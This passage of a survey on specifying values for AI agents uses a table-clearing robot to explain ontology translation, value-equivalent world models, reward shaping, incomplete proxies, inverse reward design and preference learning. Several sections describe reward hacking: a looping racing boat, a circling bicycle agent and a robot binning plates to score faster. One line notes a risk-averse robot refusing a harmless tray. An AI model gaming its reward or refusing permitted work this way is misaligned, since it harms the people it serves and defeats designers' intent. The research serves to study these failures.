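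| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The answer for old cell 3 is more debatable, because a designer who wanted the agent "two steps from the left wall" would have preferred new cell 3. The old utility function does not record which description the designer had in mind.

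De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and in this example the search often stopped at worse translations. It also matches states only by their behavior and sensor readings, so it can't distinguish two things that behave identically, even if people value them differently.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

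Wentworth (2020) considers a similar translation in *The Pointers Problem*, but from a person's model of the world to the agent's. People mostly care about things they infer, such as other people's happiness, not about the light reaching their eyes. They also care about how those things really are. Someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether it is true.

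Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some of the things a person values may not correspond to anything in the agent's model. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model contains no ghosts. The agent could use the person's model instead, but then its predictions may be wrong.

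This can also happen without any mistake about what exists. Suppose one of the household's plates belonged to a grandmother, and the robot breaks it and replaces it with an identical one. A world model that represents only each plate's shape and position can't distinguish the replacement from the original, but the difference matters to the household because it values the plate's history.

Asking people does not reliably solve the problem. Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in some of those worlds, but only a few of the pictures show mass graves. The person gives low ranks to the worlds where they see graves, and the AI concludes that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. Having people rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could predict the results.

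Each of these accounts describes a different version of the robot's problem. De Blanc's method would apply if the designer had both of the robot's models written out and wanted to carry "plate" over from one to the other. Christiano and colleagues assume that a question such as whether the plate is broken has a clear answer and that the robot's model contains it. The difficulty is extracting that answer. Wentworth's version also covers questions that the model may contain no answer to, such as whether a replacement is "the same plate". Hibbard's proposal to match written descriptions to a learned model would have to deal with all of these cases.

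### Models that keep only what affects the reward

Some training methods allow a model to lose information that people may later care about. MuZero's world model learns to predict rewards, values and the actions that its search favours. Its training never compares the predicted next state with the real one, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. The network therefore doesn't have to model irrelevant details, such as clouds in the background of a driving video.

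The theory behind this is called value equivalence. Take any function $v$ that gives each state a number. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ puts $v$ in place of the value function on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which gives a new function, $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$. A learned model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, based on its predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

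$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model passes. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) define a looser condition, calling a model *properly* value equivalent if it gives every policy in $\Pi$ its correct value function, $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$. Many different models can pass this test, and they can make arbitrary predictions about any feature that has no effect on value. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model passes for all deterministic policies, an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the real environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper bound on how far its model is from proper value equivalence.

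The guarantee holds only for the reward that the model was trained on. Suppose the robot learned this kind of model from the formula without the plate term. A clear table with the plates in the cupboard then has the same value as a clear table with the plates in the bin. The model can therefore represent both endings with the same latent state and still score all three plans correctly, at 7, 9 and 9.5. If the household then adds −30 for lost plates, no probe can distinguish the two endings, because their latent states are identical. The designer would have to retrain the world model as well as change the evaluator.

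Grimm and colleagues show that a model may discard this information, but a real network could still retain some of it. To examine MuZero's hidden states, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, which turns those states back into board positions or screen images.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well MuZero's model evaluates policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (a balancing task), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The model was very accurate over a few steps, but its errors grew over longer horizons, even for the policy that had collected its training data. The errors were larger for action sequences that this policy rarely chose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents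 learned later.

He and colleagues then removed the learned policy that guides MuZero's search and had the search estimate values by simulating random actions in the model. Planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The learned policy normally keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

This matters for changing an agent's values, because new values usually call for different actions. The robot that has always binned the plates would have to plan how to carry them, and its model evaluates such unfamiliar behaviour inaccurately, even if it still represents the plates. However, He and colleagues did not test a change of reward, and they studied MuZero without the additional training objectives that later versions use.

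Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, found that one common addition, training the model to predict its own next latent state, greatly improves such methods. They also proved that MuZero's value learning is biased when outcomes depend on chance, because the outcome the model imagines may differ from the one that occurs. Suppose carrying the stack ends at 9 if the plates survive, which happens 80% of the time, and at −21 if they break. Even if the model samples both endings with the right odds, an imagined success will be paired with a real breakage 20% of the time. If only this plan leads to these endings, the value learned for both "plates intact" and "plates broken" is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 21 = 3.

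A world model trained without rewards doesn't discard information just because it was irrelevant to one reward. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on only observations and actions. They report that it reproduces the real system over long horizons with at least ten times fewer parameters than DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or LeWorldModel. Such a model can still miss anything that doesn't affect its observations.

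### Reading and changing concepts in trained networks

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used probes to test DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. They compared the probes' errors with those of probes trained on shuffled answers. In most cases, errors were 0–7% of that baseline for positions and angles, and 3–22% for velocities. Velocity errors were noticeably higher for models that learned from images. A single image shows where a pole is but not how fast it is falling, so the model has to work out the speed from several images.

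They also gave each model a recorded sequence of actions and compared the latent states it imagined with those it computed from the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their imagined states were far off after a few steps. In Cart Pole, the imagined movements of all three image-based models departed from the real ones within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. A planner's evaluator scores imagined states, so a probe that is accurate on states computed from real observations may still score plans incorrectly.

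Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this on a simulated running cheetah. Probes could read the torso's speed from the latent states of three LeWorldModel networks with an $R^2$ of about 0.58 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Vakalis then changed the actions slightly, both in the simulator and in the model, and compared the effects on speed five steps later. The $R^2$ for the model's predicted effects was between −6.33 and −3.36, much worse than predicting no effect. The latent state as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, but the part of the change that affected speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large.

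The failure was less severe in other cases. The same measure was close to zero for five networks of another type, PreJEPA. On a task in which a robotic finger spins an object, two of three LeWorldModel networks scored about 0.3 to 0.4. All of them still did worse than a probe reading the real final state.

A model can predict rewards accurately and still make such errors. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the cheetah task. The largest was among the best at predicting rewards, but it was the worst at predicting other task-related quantities and performed very poorly on the task. LeWorldModel, which was trained without rewards, made less than half as much error as TD-MPC2 when predicting quantities of this kind. The comparison covers one task and two types of model that receive different inputs, so it is only weak evidence that training without rewards works better in general.

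A probe can find information that the network itself never uses. To test for use, researchers change the internal representation and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probed for planning concepts in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and then intervened on those concepts. The agent has no separate world model or planner, but its network develops internal plans during training. Earlier work had found where VideoMAE, a network trained on video, represents the direction of motion. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) alters that representation while the network runs, without retraining it. Box positions and directions of motion are much easier to probe for than a person's welfare, because they are easy to check against the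 truth.

### Will different learners form the same concepts?

The main reason for optimism is that some concepts are useful to anyone who wants to predict the world. In Wentworth's example, examining one tree reveals a lot about others, so even an alien or an AI with a very different model would have a reason to recognise the pattern. If the same is true of plates and people, the robot's model probably contains something close to what the household means by these words, and a designer would only have to find it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's results partly fit this view, since three types of model with different training objectives all represented positions well.

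However, a model that predicts people's reactions also needs to represent what they will believe. Even if "broken plate" is a natural concept, a probe trained on people's marks may instead find the model's representation of whether people will believe the plate is broken. Better language skills don't remove this risk, because a network that is very good at predicting what people would say about a plate could be an excellent human simulator.

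Christiano and colleagues also doubt that mismatches will be as tidy as the move from classical to quantum physics. They worry more about models that combine familiar concepts with computations that people would not recognise as concepts. Some of what people value also depends on differences between things that look alike. A tree is fairly easy to recognise from the outside, but a smiling person may be happy or in pain.

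## Stating the values directly in formulas, goal images and words

A designer may know exactly what the household wants and still be unable to write it as a reward function. Most reward functions are "Markov", meaning the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied which tasks such functions can express.

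Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the highest possible value and every other policy earns less. They prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward function can express.

In a household version of one of their examples, the robot wipes the kitchen table and then the dining table, using a red or a blue cloth for each. The household wants a different cloth on each table and doesn't care which goes where. Suppose the state records only which table the robot is at, and the rewards for using the red and blue cloths are $k_r$ and $k_b$ at the kitchen table and $d_r$ and $d_b$ at the dining table. The acceptable plans earn $k_r + d_b$ and $k_b + d_r$, and the unacceptable ones earn $k_r + d_r$ and $k_b + d_b$. The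 two acceptable plans together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both dining-table rewards by the same factor. The designer can solve the problem by adding the first cloth's colour to the state.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and under nearly all settings some of the sets had no matching reward function. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Even if a task can be expressed in each of two homes, there may be no single reward function that works in both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives only counterexamples, but *On the Limitations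 of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those that involve attitudes to risk.

### Can one number rank every outcome?

A richer state does not help if people's values do not form a single ranking. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some objectives can't be traded off against each other, and that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should therefore not use a utility function. His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible principles contradict each other:

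1. Some population of very happy people, H, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making everyone in H slightly happier and adding people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
3. If enough people are added, an equal population of the same total size, with lives only slightly better than those of the added people, is at least as good as the unequal one.
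4. Making everyone in this equal population slightly happier is an improvement.

Principles 2 to 4 imply that the last population is better than H, but principle 1 rules this out because the lives in that population are still barely worth living.

Eckersley proposes making the agent uncertain about which ranking is right. Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each principle add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 25%. In general, the largest probability is at least $1/(n+1)$ for a cycle of $n+1$ comparisons.

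Eckersley considers several replies. One is to learn the ranking from people instead of writing it, but the same theorem applies to a learned ranking. Another is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do. He thinks this would be irresponsible for an AI system while there is so little agreement about which one to accept. A third is that present systems make only small decisions. He answers that medical and bureaucratic systems already face such conflicts.

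The theorem shows that any complete ranking will conflict with some moral intuition, but a ranking could still be acceptable despite that conflict. An agent without a complete ranking also still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests asking a human, choosing at random or doing nothing, and admits that none of these is ideal. The objection matters little for a robot weighing plates against minutes, because most households could say how many minutes a plate is worth.

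### Why designers reward progress

A robot that is rewarded only when the table is clear has little to learn from, since it may have to try thousands of random movements before it clears a table by accident. A planner with a short horizon and no value function has a similar problem. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. It earned rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

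Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a better-known case in 2016. A boat in a racing video game looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race, according to the summary in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017).

The table-clearing robot could do the same. Suppose the designer adds 2 points for every plate the robot carries to the kitchen, and taking a plate there and back takes one minute. Each round trip then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point and leaves the plate where it started. A robot that repeats this for long enough will earn more than one that clears the table and stops.

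### The shaping theorem

The designer can prevent this by taking the 2 points away again whenever a plate goes back to the table. More generally, the designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and adds the following bonus to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps:

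$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts the same amount, so everything cancels except the first and last terms. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the bonus lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and can't change their ranking.

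For the robot, let $\Phi$ be twice the number of plates in the kitchen, with no discounting. Carrying a plate to the kitchen adds 2 points and carrying it back subtracts 2, so the round trip scores −1 for the lost minute, as it would without any bonus.

Other kinds of bonus lack this protection. Suppose that rewards are undiscounted and the agent can always return to where it started. If the bonuses around every loop add up to zero, all routes from the start to a given state give the same total bonus, which can serve as that state's potential. A bonus that does not come from a potential must therefore have a nonzero total around some loop. If the total is positive and exceeds the penalties for going round, the agent can collect it indefinitely. If it is negative, it may discourage a loop that the task requires. Ng and colleagues prove that any bonus not based on a potential can lead to worse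 policies, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original formula. For tasks that end, the potential has to be the same in every final state, normally zero. Suppose that the formula has no plate term, that there are six plates, and that the designer forgets this rule. Carrying all the plates to the kitchen then earns about 12 extra points while binning them earns none, so the robot carries them one at a time. The robot does what the designer wanted, but the theorem does not apply, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ differs between the plans. Once the designer takes back the 12 points at the end, the scores return to 7 for carrying and 9.5 for binning, and the robot throws the plates away.

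The leftover term matters especially for planners, because they always look only a limited number of steps ahead. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give a version of the theorem for this case that subtracts the last state's potential from that state's score. A planner that adds a learned value at its horizon makes this correction automatically if the value function was also trained on the shaped rewards, because each state's value is then lower by exactly $\Phi$.

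The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Every state then has a value of zero under that policy, and the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Designers don't know this function, so they use an estimate. For example, Klassen describes using minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, in a grid world where each move succeeds 80% of the time. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as starting a common learning algorithm with $\Phi$ as its first guess at the values. If that guess is too pessimistic, the agent may take exponentially long to find the goal.

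### When the formula omits something

The missing plate term is an example of a general problem that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically. In the paper's model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and want more of each. The agent receives a proxy that increases with some of these attributes and does not depend on the rest. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so beyond some point, raising one means lowering another.

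If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise the agent could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

This isn't always bad overall, because the gains might outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask when optimisation is certain to do harm. Let $C(s) \le 0$ be the constraint and $U(s)$ the true utility. They prove that, for every incomplete proxy of this kind, optimisation pushes true utility below any chosen level $u$ if the ignored attributes can fall far enough, provided that the set

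$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is closed and bounded for every $u$. They also prove the converse: if the set fails this condition for some $u$, there is an incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise without causing such harm.

The condition rules out worlds in which ever larger gains in one attribute can keep making up for ever larger losses in another. The proof uses the highest proxy score the agent can reach while keeping true utility at least $u$. The agent can always beat that score by giving up a little more of an ignored attribute, which takes true utility below $u$.

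The robot's case shows why gains often can't make up for the losses. Clearing the table instantly would score 10 on the shortened formula, only 3 more than carrying the plates one at a time, so the robot can gain at most 3 points in time while the household loses 30 in plates. The loss stops at 30 because there is only one set of plates. If the formula also omits the floor, the furniture and the cat, the total loss can be much larger.

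Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If all four are at 5, total utility is 20. Maximizing revenue and engagement together raises each to about 7.1 but leaves the other two at zero, so total utility falls to 14.1. When the researchers simulated this process from a less efficient starting point, utility rose at first and then fell below its initial level, whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

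The theorem assumes that the agent optimises without limit and that the proxy never changes. Utility can be higher if people update the proxy as they go, or if the reward function can refer to the whole state. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which even a proxy that covers everything people care about can lead to a catastrophic outcome.

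### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers often leave things out of the formula, the agent could allow for this when interpreting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design. The agent assumes that the designer chose a formula that worked well in the situations they had in mind, and infers which true rewards would have led them to choose it.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice builds a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function does not cover lava. The robot then encounters lava, and an agent that takes the formula literally drives straight through it. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that Alice would have seen the same behaviour in her tests whether or not her formula penalised lava, so it draws no conclusion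 about lava from the missing penalty.

In the formula, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a course of events $\xi$, such as how long it took and how many plates it cost. The true weights on these features are $w^*$, the weights that the designer wrote down are $\tilde w$, and $\tilde M$ is the environment that the designer had in mind. The probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\right]\right),$$

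where the expectation is over what a robot using $\tilde w$ would do in $\tilde M$. Designers are thus more likely to write formulas that produce good behaviour by their true standards, and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The agent then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*).$$

Suppose the table-clearing robot initially believes there is a 50% chance that the household loses 30 points if the plates are lost, and a 50% chance that it loses nothing. Suppose also that the designer could have written the formula with or without the plate term. If the test kitchen had no bin and the robot could carry only one plate at a time, both formulas would have produced the same behaviour. The designer was then equally likely to write either, so the robot's belief stays at 50%.

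If the test kitchen did have a bin, the formula without the plate term would have led the robot to throw the plates away during the tests. With $\beta = 0.1$, a designer who values the plates at 30 would write this formula about 6% of the time, compared with 56% for a designer who doesn't value them. The robot's belief that the plates matter therefore falls to about 10%. So the robot draws different conclusions from the same formula depending on where the designer tested it.

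At 50%, losing the plates has an expected penalty of 15 points, so the robot carries them one at a time. At 10%, the expected penalty is only 3 points, and carrying them in a stack has the highest expected score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine inverse reward design with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to the worst cases. A robot that judged each plan by its worst case would carry the plates one at a time at either level of belief.

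"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in grid worlds called Lavaland. In the harder versions, the robot avoided lava even though it received only raw sensor features, with no indicator for lava. Another version tested reward hacking with cells that looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another. An agent that took the formula literally went to these cells, while the inverse-reward-design agent went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The method substantially outperformed the literal agent in both kinds of test.

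The calculation takes a lot of computation because the probabilities must add up to 1 over all the formulas the designer could have written, and each formula requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by using a sample of formulas, or by treating the robot's behaviour in the test environment as an expert demonstration. The method also requires knowing which situations the designer considered, and its candidate rewards must include something close to the true one. If the robot is also strongly risk-averse, it could refuse a harmless new serving tray just because no tray appeared in the tests.

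### Showing the agent a picture of the goal

Instead of writing a formula, the user can show the agent an image of the desired result, as with V-JEPA 2-AC. But the straight-line distance to the goal image's latent code can mislead the planner, as it did in the task with two rooms joined by a doorway.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, trained the latent code so that its distances behave like a value function. If $E$ is the encoder, $s$ the current state and $g$ the goal, they define

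$$V(s,g) = -\lVert E(s) - E(g)\rVert$$

and charge the agent 1 point for every step that it is not at the goal. By the Bellman equation, $V(s,g)$ should then equal $-1 + \gamma V(s',g)$ for the best next state $s'$. The training data come from random movements, most of which do not head for the goal. The training therefore counts an error more heavily when the next state turns out better than expected, which pulls the estimate towards the value of the best moves in the data.

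They also tried a "quasi-distance", which can differ between the two directions. Ordinary distance is the same both ways, so it can't represent that a plate takes a second to break and can't be made whole again. The table shows how often the planner reached the goal in a room divided by a wall with a door, using small or large steps, and in a maze whose layout did not appear in training.

| Training of the latent code | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
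|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only (best version) | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Distance as a value function | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Quasi-distance as a value function | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Quasi-distance and prediction together | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The improvement is clearest for small steps. The maze figures come from only 80 trials each, so the gain from 54% to 63% could be due to chance. Training the code for prediction and value together worked worse than training it for value first and then fitting the predictor.

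The planner still failed in more than a quarter of the small-step and maze trials. Destrade and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate values for distant goals. The training data contain few examples of states far from a given goal, and discounting makes the differences in value between such states very small. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, for example, moving one step closer improves the value by 1 point when the goal is one step away, but by only 0.006 points when it is 100 steps away. Small errors in the network can hide such a difference. The method is also biased when outcomes depend on chance, because it gives too much weight to lucky results.

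A better distance measure makes the robot more likely to reach the pictured state, but it doesn't make the picture a better description of what the user wants. If the picture shows a clear table but not the cupboard or the bin, all three of the robot's plans can match it. The penalty for each step then favours the fastest plan, which is to bin the plates. A picture can also include details that don't matter, such as a moved chair or the light at a certain time of day, and the planner may spend effort reproducing them.

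### Describing the goal in words

A written instruction avoids these irrelevant details, but the agent needs a way to judge how well each predicted result fits it. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to judge this in five text environments, including household chores, science experiments and online shopping. Their benchmark contains 2,454 recorded attempts. The correct reward rises steadily towards 1 as the agent approaches the goal in successful attempts, and stays at 0 in failed attempts made of random actions.

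The error scale runs from 0, for perfect agreement with the correct rewards, to 1, for exact opposites. Scores unrelated to the correct rewards have an error of about 0.71. A language model trained to predict rewards in the household environment had an error of 0.21 there but 0.62 in the shopping environment. Across all five environments, errors were 138% higher in new ones than in the one used for training. VLWM-critic, an evaluator from an earlier vision-language world model, had the highest error at 0.74, compared with 0.54 for a rule that simply raised the reward at every step.

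StateFactory, Shen and colleagues' method, needs no reward training. A language model turns the current situation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table, and does the same for the goal. For each object in the goal, the method finds the best match in the current situation, then averages how similar their attributes are. The language model updates its description of the goal as the task proceeds. StateFactory's errors were 60% lower than VLWM-critic's and 8% lower than those of a language model asked to rate progress directly. Agents that used StateFactory to guide planning had success rates 21.64% higher in the household environment and 12.40% higher in the science environment than agents that acted without planning.

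Averaging similarities can give partial credit for the wrong result. Suppose the instruction is to put the clean plates in the cupboard, and the robot plans to leave a clean plate in the bin. If "bin" and "cupboard" have a similarity of 0.2 and the cleanliness matches perfectly, the plate scores (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6. A dirty plate on the table would score less, so the planner could treat the plate in the bin as progress.

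StateFactory also compares only the attributes in its description of the goal, so anything missing from that description does not affect the score, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. If the instruction is "clear the table" and the description contains only an empty table, all three plans get the full score. A language model might add on its own that the plates should end up intact in the cupboard, because it was trained on a lot of text about how people clear tables. This could be a major advantage of words over formulas, but Shen and colleagues' benchmark does not test it, because its correct rewards measure only progress towards the stated goal.

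## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A household that forgot to mention the plates can still object to a clip of the robot binning them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such reactions to train agents, and one of their examples of a task without an obvious reward function is cleaning a table. Earlier researchers had learned from rankings and comparisons in much smaller problems, often with features that they chose by hand. The 2017 method uses deep networks and repeats four steps:

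1. The agent acts, and the program cuts short clips from the recordings.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or answers that they can't compare them.
3. The reward model learns to give the preferred clip a higher total.
4. The agent trains on the rewards that this model predicts, which changes its behaviour and supplies new clips.

### From choices to numbers

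Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the reward model's totals for two clips, added up over their steps. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns them into the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of

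$$-\mu \ln P - (1-\mu)\ln(1-P)$$

over all comparisons. Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and ½ if they called them equal.

Suppose an early reward model has learned that people like speed, but nothing about plates. It gives a total reward of 2 to a clip of the robot sweeping the plates into the bin, and 0.5 to a clip of the robot carrying one plate. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person will prefer the first clip. If the person did, the loss would be 0.20. The person chooses the careful clip instead, so the loss is 1.70, and training raises that clip's total relative to the other's. If ten people compare this pair and nine choose the careful clip, the best fit puts its total $\ln(9/1) \approx 2.2$ points higher, which gives it a 90% predicted chance of being chosen.

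*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that the best possible fit recovers the true pattern of preferences whenever a Bradley–Terry model can represent it. Even then, the answers leave two aspects of the reward undetermined.

Human comparisons don't reliably determine the scale of the learned reward. If all ten people choose the careful clip, a larger lead for that clip always fits the data better, so only the training settings stop the lead from growing. If nine out of ten choose it, the fitted lead is 2.2 points. That number measures how reliably people chose the clip, and they might choose just as reliably when the difference is trivial. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which plan scores highest, but the scale matters if the designer adds a handwritten term, such as −1 per minute, to the learned reward.

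Comparing clips of equal length also can't reveal the reward's offset, a constant added at every step, because it adds the same amount to both clips. But the offset matters when plans differ in length. If the robot's learned reward were correct except for being 2 points too low for every minute, the score for carrying the plates singly would fall from 6.7 to 0.7 and the score for the stack only from 3 to 1, so the robot would carry the stack. A planner that always scores the same number of steps avoids this problem. Christiano and colleagues centred the predicted rewards on zero. They also removed episodes of varying length from their tests, but they did so because an episode ending when a robot fell over gave the agent information about its task.

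### Games, simulated robots and a backflip

The first tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and the agent never saw the true reward in any of them. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robot agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari agents received 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. In Q*bert the agent failed to complete the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it beat a standard agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Clips lasted one or two seconds and contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

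Christiano and colleagues also taught agents behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

The timing of the comparisons mattered. If they all came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task, and the agent learned to do only that part well. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played very long rallies.

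To decide which clips to show, the program trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most, which is a form of active learning. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement shows that the predictions for a pair are uncertain, but resolving it may not change what the agent does.

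These agents had no world model, so every clip showed something the agent had already done. This does no harm in a simulator, but with a real robot, people could object to it throwing the plates away only after it had done so.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

With a world model, people can judge behaviour before it happens. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It trains a world model on recordings without rewards, then searches the model for imagined sequences of events worth asking the user about. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and four networks learn to predict the labels. ReQueST could also use comparisons, but the experiments used only these labels.

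Each search looks for the course of events $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the clip would be, $p$ is its probability according to the world model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Ideally $J$ would be the improvement in the finished agent's performance that the answer would bring. Since nobody can compute this for realistic problems, ReQueST uses four substitutes and makes a separate clip for each.

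| The search looks for | Purpose | Resulting clip in a racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement between the networks | Settle doubtful cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car drives along the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
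| Greatest distance from labelled clips | Cover more kinds of situation | The car stands still |

Searching for the highest predicted reward would help most in the plates example. A reward model based only on speed and clear tables gives its highest score to throwing the plates in the bin, so this search would show the household a clip of that before any plates were thrown away.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, steering a point around a trap to a goal, and the racing game, with a simulated user. In the baseline methods, the user labelled only behaviour that the agent had carried out in its training environment. In the steering task, training started far from the trap and the test started close to it. Agents trained with the baseline methods had never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap. Its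 reward model at first rated the area beyond the goal too highly, because the example runs showed good states in that direction. The first highest-reward clips went straight to that area, and the user's labels corrected the error.

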